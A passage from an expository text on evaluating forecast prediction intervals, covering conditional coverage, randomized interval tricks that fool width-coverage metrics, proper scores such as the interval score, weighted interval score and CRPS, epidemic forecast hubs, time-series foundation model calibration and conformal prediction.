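On quiet days, the range's coverage of 92% looks fine because too many waits fall below the range but almost none fall above it. The range is about three times as wide as the true central interval for those days (0.3 to 15.0 minutes). On busy days, the upper end is too low, and twice as many callers as intended wait longer than that.

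Misses can also cluster in time. *Local Matters* (Sanchela and Anand, 2026) gives an example from wind power, where a neural network's intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 time steps but only 54.7% in some selected 24-hour windows. Sanchela and Anand picked bad windows, and any forecaster has some. But if each hour had an independent 10% chance of a miss, coverage would be that low on fewer than one day in 100,000, so selection can't explain much of the gap. An operator who schedules a day at a time would have had intervals that missed in nearly half the hours on those days.

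The groups must be ones a forecaster could identify in advance. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026), on processes inside clouds, reports coverage near 90% overall but finds that the intervals typically miss the largest true rates. Some of these misses are unavoidable, since even the helpline's exact central interval ends at 30.0 minutes and misses every longer wait. Grouping cases by predicted rate instead of true rate would separate bad intervals from surprising outcomes.

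Conditional coverage can also be used to rank forecasting models. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage*, estimate each model's coverage given all the variables that any of the competing models use, and compare how far it strays from the nominal level on average. They apply this to Growth-at-Risk, a forecast of how badly the economy might do in an unlucky quarter. None of the rival models beat a standard one based on an index of financial conditions for quarterly GDP. With monthly industrial production instead, some rivals did better one quarter ahead, probably because the longer series made the test more powerful. They prefer coverage to pinball loss here because regulators fix the probability, and a gap in coverage is easier to interpret than a gap in a combined loss. The comparison still averages over good and bad times.

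### Shorter intervals by lottery

Average width can also mislead. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two doctors. After a certain treatment, 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a randomly chosen three-quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0 years". Both have 60% coverage, since Bob's is 0.75 × 80%, but Alice's average width is 4 years and Bob's is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. Bob does better on these measures, although he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

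The trick works for any target coverage c. The forecaster picks a higher coverage u, issues the wider interval with probability c/u, and issues a single point otherwise. If W(u) is the width needed for coverage u, the average width is (c/u) × W(u), which is less than W(c) whenever

W(u)/u < W(c)/c.

The lottery therefore reduces the average width if width per unit of coverage falls as coverage rises. For the doctors, it falls from 4/0.6 = 6.67 to 5/0.8 = 6.25. On the helpline, each additional point of coverage requires more width than the one before, so the lottery increases the average width. Min and colleagues prove that the lottery also fails when the errors follow a bell curve. It succeeds when an interval has to cross a region with few outcomes to reach one with many. In their simulation, the errors had two peaks, one on either side of the prediction. At a nominal coverage of 90%, the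 lottery cut the average width from 22.89 to 22.61 with no loss of coverage.

They then tried the lottery on ten real datasets, after shifting the outcomes by 5 to 20 units to imitate a model with a systematic error. It gave shorter intervals on nine of them. The reduction ranged from almost nothing (20.81 to 20.80 on a dataset of Facebook posts) to 5% (10.14 to 9.63 on a dataset of Tennessee school pupils). The original intervals were about twice as wide as the shift on every dataset, so the artificial error accounts for most of their width and creates the conditions that suit the lottery. Min and colleagues present the trick as a warning rather than a method, and their experiments show that it can work on realistic data, but they don't estimate how many published improvements depend on anything like it.

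Bob passes both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's coverage tests because he chooses at random which patients get the interval "0 to 0 years", so his misses are independent and occur at the stated rate. Grouping patients by age or illness doesn't reveal the trick either. Min and colleagues prove that if the original intervals have correct coverage given a patient's features, so do the randomised ones. The trick shows up only when someone groups the forecasts by interval, because "0 to 0 years" practically never contains the outcome.

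Min and colleagues also propose checking interval stability, which measures how much the width for the same case varies when the method runs again on the same calibration data. It is zero for ordinary conformal intervals, which are the same on every run, and between 0.58 and 1.26 for the lottery on the ten datasets. A legitimate method that retrains part of its model on each run had values from 0.01 to 1.41, so a high value is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove a trick. A low value doesn't rule one out either. If Bob chose the unlucky patients by the last digits of their file numbers, each patient would get the same interval every time, and the measure would be zero.

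The interval score, which adds a penalty to the width for each miss, removes the incentive altogether. Suppose 60% of patients recover in the first 4 years, 20% between 4 and 5 years, and 20% between 5 and 10, with recoveries spread evenly within each period. For a 60% interval, the penalty is 5 points for each year by which the recovery time falls outside the interval.

| Forecast | Expected interval score |
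|---|---|
| Alice: always "0 to 4" | 8.0 |
| Bob: "0 to 5" to three patients in four, otherwise "0 to 0" | 10.1 |
| Always "0 to 5" | 7.5 |
| Central 60% interval, 1.3 to 5.0 | 6.8 |

For any one patient, no interval has a better expected score than the true central interval. Choosing at random among several intervals doesn't help, because the expected score is then a weighted average of their expected scores and can't be better than the best of them. Bob's "0 to 0" scores 18 on average, and he would do better to say "0 to 5" every time. The interval score penalizes each forecast for its own miss, whereas averaging width and coverage separately lets a forecaster narrow the interval for one patient and use the width saved to increase coverage for another.

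### The coverage-width criterion

Khosravi and co-authors merged the two averages into a single number, the coverage-width criterion, and used it to tune and compare intervals for electricity demand, prices and wind power. If W is the average width and C the empirical coverage, it is

W if C ≥ 1 − α, and W × [1 + exp(η × (1 − α − C))] if C < 1 − α,

where η sets the strength of the penalty and lower values are better.

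The score jumps when observed coverage falls below the nominal level. At a nominal coverage of 90% and η = 20, a method with 900 hits in 1,000 gets a score equal to its average width, while one with 899 hits gets 2.02 times its average width. A forecaster whose true coverage is exactly 90% falls below 90% in 42% of samples of 100 forecasts, and its score then more than doubles by chance. Because the penalty multiplies the width, a point forecast scores zero, the best possible value, however often it misses, which is an extreme form of Casella's paradox.

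Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that the criterion is not proper, so a forecaster can improve the score without improving the forecast. Their example is a quantity between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², which is highest at the two ends. The central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its criterion value is its width, 0.966. Suppose a forecaster instead issues the full range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten, at random, and the single point 0.5 otherwise. Coverage is still 90% and the average width is 0.9, so the criterion favours this forecaster, whose intervals convey only the range of possible values. The strategy is the same as Bob's lottery, but was published twelve years earlier. Under the interval score, the true interval does better, with 0.98 against 1.65.

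Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) published a reply, *Closure to the Discussion*, in the same issue, and the criterion has stayed in use. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to decide how smooth its fitted curves should be. It sets η to 20 so that a model with slightly low coverage can still be chosen if its intervals are much shorter. The danger is smaller there than in a competition, because the criterion only chooses among a fixed list of smooth models, none of which randomizes its intervals, but it can still choose the wrong one.

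*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* rejects the criterion as hard to interpret and theoretically unsound, and starts from the interval score instead. It raises the penalty for misses whenever a method's coverage falls below the acceptable level described above. For 84 hits in 100, the increase is about 14%. The penalty stays proportional to distance and has no jump, but the modified score loses part of what makes the interval score proper. Widening the true central interval very slightly barely worsens the ordinary score and lowers the risk of the increased penalty, so a forecaster does better by reporting intervals a little wider than the true ones.

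### Splitting the interval score into parts

A single score doesn't tell a forecaster what went wrong. An average interval score of 74 could come from ignorance or from overconfidence. Allen and colleagues separate the two by writing the expected score as

uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the expected score of the best single interval for all cases, which runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of all outcomes. It depends on the problem, not the forecaster. The other two terms use corrected intervals, which replace each interval the forecaster issued with the true central interval for the cases that received it. Discrimination is how much better the corrected intervals score than the single interval, so it measures the information in the forecasts. Miscalibration is how much worse the original intervals score than the corrected ones. It is zero only if every interval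 the forecaster issues has the right share of misses on each side, a property called auto-calibration.

On the helpline with quiet and busy days, the uncertainty is 65.85. Besides the forecaster who ignores the day, the table includes two who know whether it is quiet or busy. One gives the exact central interval for each kind of day, and the other believes that waits are half as long as they are.

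| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Interval score | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the day | 90% | 45.7 | 65.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the day | 90% | 36.8 | 49.63 | 16.22 | 0 |
| Knows the day, halves the waits | 75% | 18.4 | 74.39 | 16.22 | 24.76 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst score but as much information as the best one, and would match that score by doubling every interval.

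Real forecasters rarely issue the same interval twice, so there is no group of identical forecasts to correct. Allen and colleagues therefore assume that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. One interval counts as higher than another if neither of its ends is lower. Two intervals have no order if one lies inside the other. Isotonic distributional regression then estimates a distribution of outcomes for each forecast, subject to that order, and the 5% and 95% quantiles of this distribution form the corrected interval. This tests a slightly weaker property than auto-calibration, but that property still implies the correct overall miss rate on each side. The estimated terms are never negative and always add up to the average score.

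Allen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, following the random-centre simulation of Gneiting and colleagues. They compared the ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters and three others. The mean-biased forecaster sees the centre but places the curve one unit too high or too low, at random. The sign-biased forecaster gets the sign of the centre wrong. The mixed forecaster behaves like the climatological one half the time and like the sign-biased one the other half.

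| Forecaster | Interval score | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.23 | 88% | 3.29 |
| Unfocused | 4.56 | 89% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 5.92 | 91% | 4.65 |
| Mean-biased | 6.55 | 73% | 3.29 |
| Mixed | 10.46 | 73% | 3.95 |
| Sign-biased | 14.55 | 56% | 3.29 |

Three forecasters share the smallest width, but one has the best score in the table and another has the worst. The mean-biased forecaster's intervals are 29% narrower than the climatological forecaster's, but they score worse because miscalibration hurts the score more than the extra information helps it. A hit-rate test could also mislead. If the ideal forecaster's 88% stands for exactly 880 hits, Kupiec's ratio is 4.2 and the ideal forecaster fails the test, while the climatological one passes.

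The sign-biased forecaster shows a limit of the method. Its intervals contain full information about the centre, and anyone who noticed the error could correct them by flipping their sign. But they rank the outcomes in reverse, so the estimated discrimination is zero. Allen and colleagues consider such forecasts unlikely in practice.

They also applied the decomposition to eight prediction methods on three real datasets: test results from a Tennessee study of class sizes (433 test cases), bicycle hire in Washington (2,178) and the number of comments on Facebook posts (8,190). Coverage was between 87% and 91% for every method on every dataset, so coverage hardly distinguished the methods. Width was sometimes misleading, as a few of the results show. The conformalised network is a quantile network with a conformal adjustment.

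| Dataset | Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | Quantile network | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Bicycles | Conformalised quantile network | 90% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Facebook | Quantile network | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |
| Facebook | Conformalised quantile network | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Facebook | Locally adjusted random forest | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |

On the bicycle data, two methods have the same coverage and width, but one has a score 15% lower. On the Facebook data, the conformalised network is narrower and covers slightly more than the quantile network, yet its score is much worse because its misses are larger. The random forest on the same data has high discrimination and miscalibration terms, so its fairly short intervals are informative but wrong in particular cases. No method was fully calibrated on any dataset. Allen and colleagues conclude that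 a shorter average width indicates a better forecast when the intervals are auto-calibrated, but not when only the overall coverage is correct.

Allen and colleagues recommend at least about 500 cases for these estimates, and more if many of the intervals lie inside one another, because such pairs have no order and add little to the regression. The Tennessee dataset is smaller than that. Most methods there had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they scored worse than one fixed interval for every pupil would have, but this result comes from the smallest dataset. The problem with the Facebook estimates is that many posts get no comments, so the outcome often equals the lower end of the interval. The share of outcomes inside the corrected intervals can be anywhere from about 36% to 96%, depending on whether the ends count as inside.

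## Scoring many intervals at once, across levels and scales

A single 90% interval leaves out most of a forecast. Two forecasters can both give "0.5 to 30 minutes" for the next helpline wait while one expects a typical wait of 3 minutes and the other 15. Organisers who want more detail ask for several central intervals. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts for the United States from many teams, asks for a median and eleven central intervals, with nominal coverage of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98%, which makes 23 quantiles in total. Earlier influenza challenges had asked for the probability of each of a fixed set of bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that sensible bins are hard to define in an acute outbreak, because counts vary so much between places and weeks.

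### The weighted interval score

Bracher and colleagues recommend a weighted average of the interval scores and the error of the median. For K central intervals with miss probabilities α₁ to α_K, interval scores IS₁ to IS_K and median m, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½|y − m| + (α₁/2) IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) IS_K] / (K + ½).

The median counts as half an interval because it is one quantile and an interval has two. The weight α/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α in the interval score, so a miss adds one point per unit of distance outside the interval at every level. Each unit of width adds α/2 points, which is 0.45 for a 10% interval and 0.01 for a 98% interval.

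With these weights, the score is twice the average pinball loss of the 2K + 1 quantiles. It is proper because each pinball loss is proper, and Bracher and colleagues note that it stays proper under any non-negative weights. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 scored forecasts by the average pinball loss over the 1st to 99th percentiles, which is half this score.

Suppose a helpline forecaster gives the exact median, 50% interval and 90% interval, and the caller waits 20 minutes.

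| Forecast, in minutes | Charge for width | Charge for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 6.9 | none | ½ × 13.07 = 6.53 |
| 50% interval, 2.9 to 13.9 | 0.25 × 10.99 = 2.75 | 6.14 |
| 90% interval, 0.5 to 30.0 | 0.05 × 29.44 = 1.47 | 0 |
| Total | 4.22 | 12.67 |
| Total divided by 2.5 | 1.69 | 5.07 |

The score is 1.69 + 5.07 = 6.76 minutes. The 1.69 is the spread, or dispersion, and the 5.07 is under-prediction, because the caller waited longer than forecast. If the wait had been shorter than forecast, the distance penalties would have counted as over-prediction. *Interval Score*, the documentation of an R function, gives code that returns the three parts separately.

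Splitting the score into width and penalties for misses shows why one forecaster beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models, SARIMA and KCDE, that predicted the share of American doctor visits due to flu-like illness one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. Their intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses and scored 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE, where lower is better. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%, so choosing the model with coverage closest to nominal would have meant choosing the one with the worse score.

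### The continuous ranked probability score

As the forecaster adds evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which scores a whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than x, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 0 below the actual outcome y and 1 from y upwards. The integrand is the squared gap between the forecast's probability curve and the curve of someone who had known the answer. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. It is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it equals the absolute error.

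For the 20-minute wait, the exact exponential forecast has a CRPS of 7.71, and the score from all 99 percentiles is 7.78. The hub's 23 quantiles give a lower score, 6.81, because they include four extra levels in the tails, where pinball losses are small on this call. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the hub's version and the CRPS when they averaged the scores of 26 influenza models over a season.

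### How leniently it treats overconfidence

Averaging scores over levels changes the penalty for intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and three forecasters give the correct centre but different spreads.

| Forecaster's spread | Coverage of 90% intervals | Expected 90% interval score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | 59% | 6.27 | 0.610 |
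| Correct | 90% | 4.13 | 0.564 |
| Twice the true spread | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.656 |

Halving the spread makes the 90% interval score 52% worse but the CRPS only 8% worse, because the quantiles near the middle contribute most of the CRPS and barely move when the spread changes. Both scores are proper, so the correct spread scores best on each, but an overconfident forecaster whose centre was slightly more accurate than everyone else's could still rank first on the CRPS and last on the 90% interval score. An organiser who cares about rare bad outcomes should therefore also report the scores of the wide intervals separately.

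Two of the influenza models in Bracher and colleagues' comparison, both named FluOutlook, had fairly accurate central forecasts but tails that were much too thin. They did comparatively well on the weighted interval score and the CRPS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving the actual outcome almost no probability.

Bracher and colleagues defend this leniency with an example about hospital beds. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual number is 190. The wider forecast gets the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The narrower one gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. Its score is 88.9, against 105.3 for the wider forecast, in the figures from their *Correction* (2022), where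 lower is better. Planners who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the narrower forecast and 118 with the wider one. Bracher and colleagues add that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single misguided forecast would do serious harm.

### Dividing by the scale of each series

As with the single interval score, the cases with the largest numbers dominate the average score. Bracher and colleagues want this for deaths, because forecasting 200 when 400 people die is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 die. The M4 and M5 forecasting competitions covered time series of very different sizes, so their organisers rescaled the scores.

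The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields, and asked for 95% intervals. Its mean scaled interval score averages the interval score over the forecast period, then divides by the average absolute change between past values of the series one seasonal cycle apart (one year apart for yearly data). A score of 10 means that the average interval score is ten times this typical change, whatever the units.

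Entrants in the 2020 M5 competition forecast nine quantiles of daily Walmart sales, which give the median and the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The competition scored these forecasts with the weighted scaled pinball loss, which divides each series' pinball loss by the average absolute day-to-day change in its past sales, then weights the series by its share of recent revenue.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasters predict sales at two shops. Sales usually change by 100 units a day at the large shop and by 2 at the small one. The large shop earns 95% of the revenue.

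| | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the large shop | 500 | 550 |
| Score at the small shop | 16 | 8 |
| Plain average | 258 | 279 |
| Average after scaling, as in M4 | 6.5 | 4.75 |
| Scaled and weighted by revenue, as in M5 | 5.15 | 5.43 |

Forecaster X is 9% better at the large shop, and Y is twice as good at the small one. X has the better plain average score, Y has the better average after scaling, and X is ahead again when the average is weighted by revenue.

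Scaling leaves the forecaster's best report for each series unchanged because the divisor comes from past data. Dividing a forecast by the value observed later can produce an improper score, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Even with a divisor from the past, a series that hardly moved has a tiny divisor, so a modest change in the future can give it a score far larger than the others.

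### Scoring on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of the forecast quantiles and of the outcome before computing the score. The resulting score is one of the alternatives for central intervals that Brehmer and Gneiting describe, so forecasters still score best on average by reporting the true quantiles.

Taking the logarithm after scoring, instead of before, makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the true distribution had a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, but the forecast with the best logged score had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is too narrow.

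The argument for scoring epidemic forecasts on the log scale starts from exponential growth. Suppose a region's 100 cases grow at a rate of 0.5 a week, reaching 272 in two weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.3 predicts 182, which is 90 too low. One who assumes 0.7 predicts 406, which is 134 too high. Both misjudged the growth rate by 0.2, but the absolute error is 50% larger for the forecaster who overestimated it. On the log scale, both errors are 0.4.

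Taking logarithms also evens out the influence of large and small places. In Bosse and colleagues' data, the score of a two-week case forecast grew roughly as the 0.88th power of the predicted number, so a region with ten times the cases had about 7.5 times the score. After the log transform, the expected scores for predictions of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of only about two.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every value before taking logs. This gives intervals that reach down to zero a large width penalty. The interval from 0 to 50 is 25% wider than the one from 10 to 50 on the ordinary scale, but 2.6 times as wide on the log scale. Adding 10 instead of 1 would reduce this effect, so the organiser's choice of constant affects the ranking.

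They tested the change on the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using seven models' forecasts of weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. The ensemble, a combination of the teams' forecasts, came first on both scales. The ranks of other models moved:

- The hub's baseline, a simple reference forecast, fell for cases because it often gave substantial probability to zero, which made it very wide on the log scale.
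- A model called ILM-EKF rose for cases, because the log scale charges less for overshooting.

The log transformation mostly preserved rankings on any single forecast. The averages changed because different weeks and countries counted most. Scores on the original scale penalize forecasters who predict further growth after the peak has passed. Scores on the log scale give more weight to missing an upswing while numbers are still low, when a warning may be most useful. Before the comparison, Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, along with a few wildly wrong forecasts, so the results describe how models perform on fairly clean data.

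They recommend reporting both scales. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, go further and build a threshold of practical usefulness into the weighted interval score, so the evaluation depends on what the user needs the forecast for.

### What the competitions and hubs found

Slawek Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won M4 on both intervals and point forecasts. Its scaled interval score was 12.2, compared with 14.3 for the runner-up, a weighted combination of standard methods, and 24.1 for the naive benchmark, which repeats the last observed value. The naive intervals covered about 86% of outcomes instead of 95%, while the two leading entries came within about a percentage point of the target. The organisers called these the first methods they knew of that had not considerably underestimated uncertainty. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues,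 2026) reports that the top places in M5 went to gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision rules fitted to past sales, prices and calendar events.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates weekly case forecasts from 24 teams, one to four weeks ahead. Ensembles did better than other approaches. But when cases were rising quickly, in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. Misses were therefore at least ten times as common as the stated 5%, at a time when hospitals most needed a warning. Public communication of the case forecasts paused during the period.

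Forecasts of deaths were more reliable, because deaths follow cases by several weeks. Over the first year and a half of the American hub, the ensemble was more consistently accurate than any of the models in it. One reason is that the teams' errors partly cancel.

An ensemble doesn't always rank first. In the 2021–22 season of FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, only 6 of 23 models had a better weighted interval score than the baseline for hospital admissions, and the ensemble ranked second. In 2022–23, 12 of 18 beat the baseline and the ensemble ranked fifth. The ensemble's 95% coverage also got worse the further ahead it forecast.

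Hubs usually rank teams by relative scores, because teams skip weeks and some weeks are much harder to forecast than others. For each pair of models, the organisers divide one model's average score by the other's, using only the targets that both models forecast. A model's relative score is the geometric mean of its ratios. A team therefore gains little by not submitting forecasts during a surge.

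### Foundation models for time series

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained once on a large, mixed collection of series that can then forecast series outside that collection without further training. Most current models output quantiles and learn by minimising pinball loss.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared five foundation models with two conventional models on six datasets, including blood glucose, crime reports and shop sales. The conventional models were ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. They measured calibration error, the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of outcomes that fell below the quantile, over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. The foundation models' error was about five percentage points or less on every dataset except patents, where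 every method did badly. ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger errors, usually because their intervals were too wide.

On the glucose data, a scaled sum of pinball losses, often used in place of the CRPS, instead put ARIMA ahead. Adler and colleagues conclude that such scores can't establish calibration because they combine it with accuracy and sharpness. The bell-curve example above shows how weakly these scores can reflect calibration.

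*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is broader, testing 14 models on the 55 short-term tasks of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. The table shows the paper's calibration errors beside the CRPS results that Meyer and colleagues report for the same models on the whole benchmark. The CRPS is scaled so that a forecast that repeats the previous season scores 1.

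| Model | Relative CRPS | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 6.4 |
| TiRex | 0.489 | 5.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.490 | 7.4 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.544 | 6.3 |
| Sundial | 0.559 | 14.7 |

Sundial's 80% intervals cover only 40% of outcomes, yet its CRPS is 44% better than the seasonal benchmark's and only 3% worse than that of TabPFN-TS, whose calibration error is less than half as large. Someone choosing a model by CRPS alone would see Sundial as slightly weaker than TabPFN-TS and would not learn how poor its coverage is.

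Intervals that are too narrow become a more serious problem over long horizons. Many models forecast in blocks, and some, including TimesFM and an earlier Chronos model, add the median of each block to the history as if it had happened before forecasting the next. Each new forecast then ignores the uncertainty in the previous blocks, so later intervals are too narrow. Adler and colleagues found that every model that forecast in blocks was overconfident on long forecasts, and that shorter blocks made this worse. Some models instead carry the uncertainty forward by continuing several possible histories. Adler and colleagues found better calibration when these histories were many random samples from the forecast than when there was one for each quantile, but random sampling takes more computing.

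*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six models' 80% intervals on traffic, electricity and share-price data. On second-by-second vehicle counts at a Romanian junction, TimesFM and Moirai had nearly perfect coverage 10 seconds ahead. For 1,800-second forecasts, coverage fell to about 7% for TimesFM and 24% for Moirai, while Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six points of 80%. The recording lasts only about two hours, so the longest test has two forecast windows and the exact percentages are unreliable.

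The electricity data, 17 months of hourly load on the Polish grid, give firmer evidence. For forecasts four weeks ahead, Moirai's typical error was 6.6%, close to Chronos-2's 6.4%. But the average distance by which outcomes fell outside Moirai's intervals was more than four times as large as for half-day forecasts. TiRex's coverage stayed within four percentage points of 80% in every test on these data.

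Users can correct some miscalibration without retraining the model by comparing its early forecasts with the outcomes and relabelling its quantiles. On a set of daily traffic speeds in Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes. In the early forecasts, the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles behaved like true 5% and 95% quantiles, and the interval between them covered 91%. Over 42 dataset configurations, relabelling cut the overall calibration error by 37%.

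Relabelling can't fix errors that cancel in the average, because one relabelling for all hours moves every interval in the same direction. On hourly Seattle traffic, the model Moirai-Small had an overall calibration error of only 0.8 percentage points, but its coverage was too high at some hours of the day and too low at others, by as much as 38 points. After relabelling, the error measured separately for each hour rose on average from 10.5 points to 11.7.

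## Building shorter intervals from data without losing coverage

Real forecasters don't know the helpline's exact distribution and must estimate an interval from records of past calls. Estimation errors can leave a "90%" interval covering much less than 90%, especially when the forecaster is looking for a narrow one.

### Why the narrowest estimated interval covers too little

The plain recipe starts by training a model with pinball loss at many levels, such as 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. For each caller, the model then gives an estimated quantile Q(p) at every level p. To get a 90% interval, the forecaster computes the width

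Q(β + 0.9) − Q(β)

for β = 1%, 2%, …, 9% and keeps the narrowest interval. If the estimates for the helpline were perfect, β = 1% would win with a range of 0.1 to 24.1 minutes. That is about a minute wider than the true shortest interval, because the model has no 0% quantile.

When the estimates contain errors, some of the nine intervals look narrower than they should and others look wider. The search tends to pick one that looks too narrow, so the chosen interval's coverage tends to be too low.

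Suppose the forecaster has 100 past times for the delivery that is equally likely at any moment of an hour, and looks for a window that starts at one of them, ends at another and holds 90. There are eleven such windows. The 100 deliveries divide the hour into 101 gaps, equally long on average, and each window spans 89 of them. If the forecaster decides beforehand to use the window from the 6th delivery to the 95th, it therefore covers 89/101, or 88.1%, of future deliveries on average. The narrowest of the eleven covers only 85.4% on average. With 1,000 past deliveries the figures are 89.8% and 88.8%, so more data reduces this shortfall but doesn't remove it.

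To detect the shortfall, the forecaster needs deliveries that weren't used to choose the window, because they chose it to contain 90 of the original 100.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses such fresh data to set the width. Suppose a model predicts each caller's wait from the time of day. The forecaster trains it on some of the records and sets 19 other calls aside for calibration. For each of these, the forecaster computes a score that measures how badly the prediction fits the outcome. The simplest score is the absolute error. Sorted, the 19 errors in minutes are

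0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2, 5.9, 6.5, 7.4, 8.8, 11.3, 19.5.

With n calibration cases, the forecaster sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 19 and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 11.3 minutes. If the model predicts 8 minutes for the next caller, the 90% interval is 8 ± 11.3, or −3.3 to 19.3 minutes.

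If the next call is exchangeable with the 19 others, meaning that the order of the calls carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. That error is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%, and the interval then contains the wait. The guarantee needs no other assumption, so it holds for any model and any distribution, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

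Using n + 1 instead of n matters in small samples. With ten calibration errors, n + 1 gives position 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to the 10th smallest error, and a new error stays within that limit 10 times in 11, or 91%. Using n gives the 9th smallest, which covers a new error only 9 times in 11, or 82%. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) states the correction as a lemma about slightly inflated quantiles. With fewer than nine calibration errors, the position is larger than the number of errors, so the only valid 90% interval of this kind is infinitely wide.

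The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the true coverage of intervals built from any one sample can be above or below it. Marques and Graziadei (2026), in *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction*, note that this variation has an exact distribution, which helps forecasters decide how many calibration cases they need. The standard deviation of the true coverage is 6.5 percentage points with 19 cases and just under one point with 999.

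### Conformalised quantile regression

The interval of 8 ± 11.3 minutes has two obvious faults. It is equally wide for every caller, and it extends below zero because it is symmetric around the prediction. Romano, Patterson and Candès dealt with the first fault by conformalising quantiles instead of a single prediction. Their model estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles for each caller, and the score is the larger of

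(5% quantile − wait) and (wait − 95% quantile).

Suppose the two quantiles are 1 and 22 minutes. A wait of 25 minutes scores 3 because it is 3 minutes outside the interval. A wait of 10 minutes scores −9 because it is 9 minutes inside the nearer end. If the calibration rule gives a score of 1.5, the forecaster moves both ends outwards by 1.5 minutes, and the interval becomes −0.5 to 23.5. If the rule gives a negative score, the original intervals were too wide and the forecaster narrows them.

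The method starts from equal tails because pinball loss makes it easy to learn the 5% and 95% quantiles directly. The quantile levels that give the shortest interval depend on the shape of each caller's distribution, and the earlier impossibility result means no loss rewards the shortest interval in general. A forecaster could use the 1% and 91% quantiles for everyone, but that would suit only callers whose waits have a long upper tail.

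Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, prove that the method is efficient in large samples under additional assumptions, and find that its intervals are typically tighter than those of another conformal quantile method. But both methods target quantiles, so if the estimates approach the true 5% and 95% quantiles, the result approaches the central interval, not the shortest one.

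### Methods that look for the shortest interval

*Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms* (Sesia and Romano, 2021) introduces conformal histogram regression, which estimates the whole distribution for each case as a histogram and finds the shortest run of bars with a given total probability. Calibration then corrects that probability. If the histograms are overconfident, the method may need the shortest run with an estimated probability of 93% to cover 90% of outcomes. The coverage guarantee holds in finite samples, however inaccurate the histograms are. If the underlying model approaches the true distribution as data accumulate, the intervals approach the shortest possible length.

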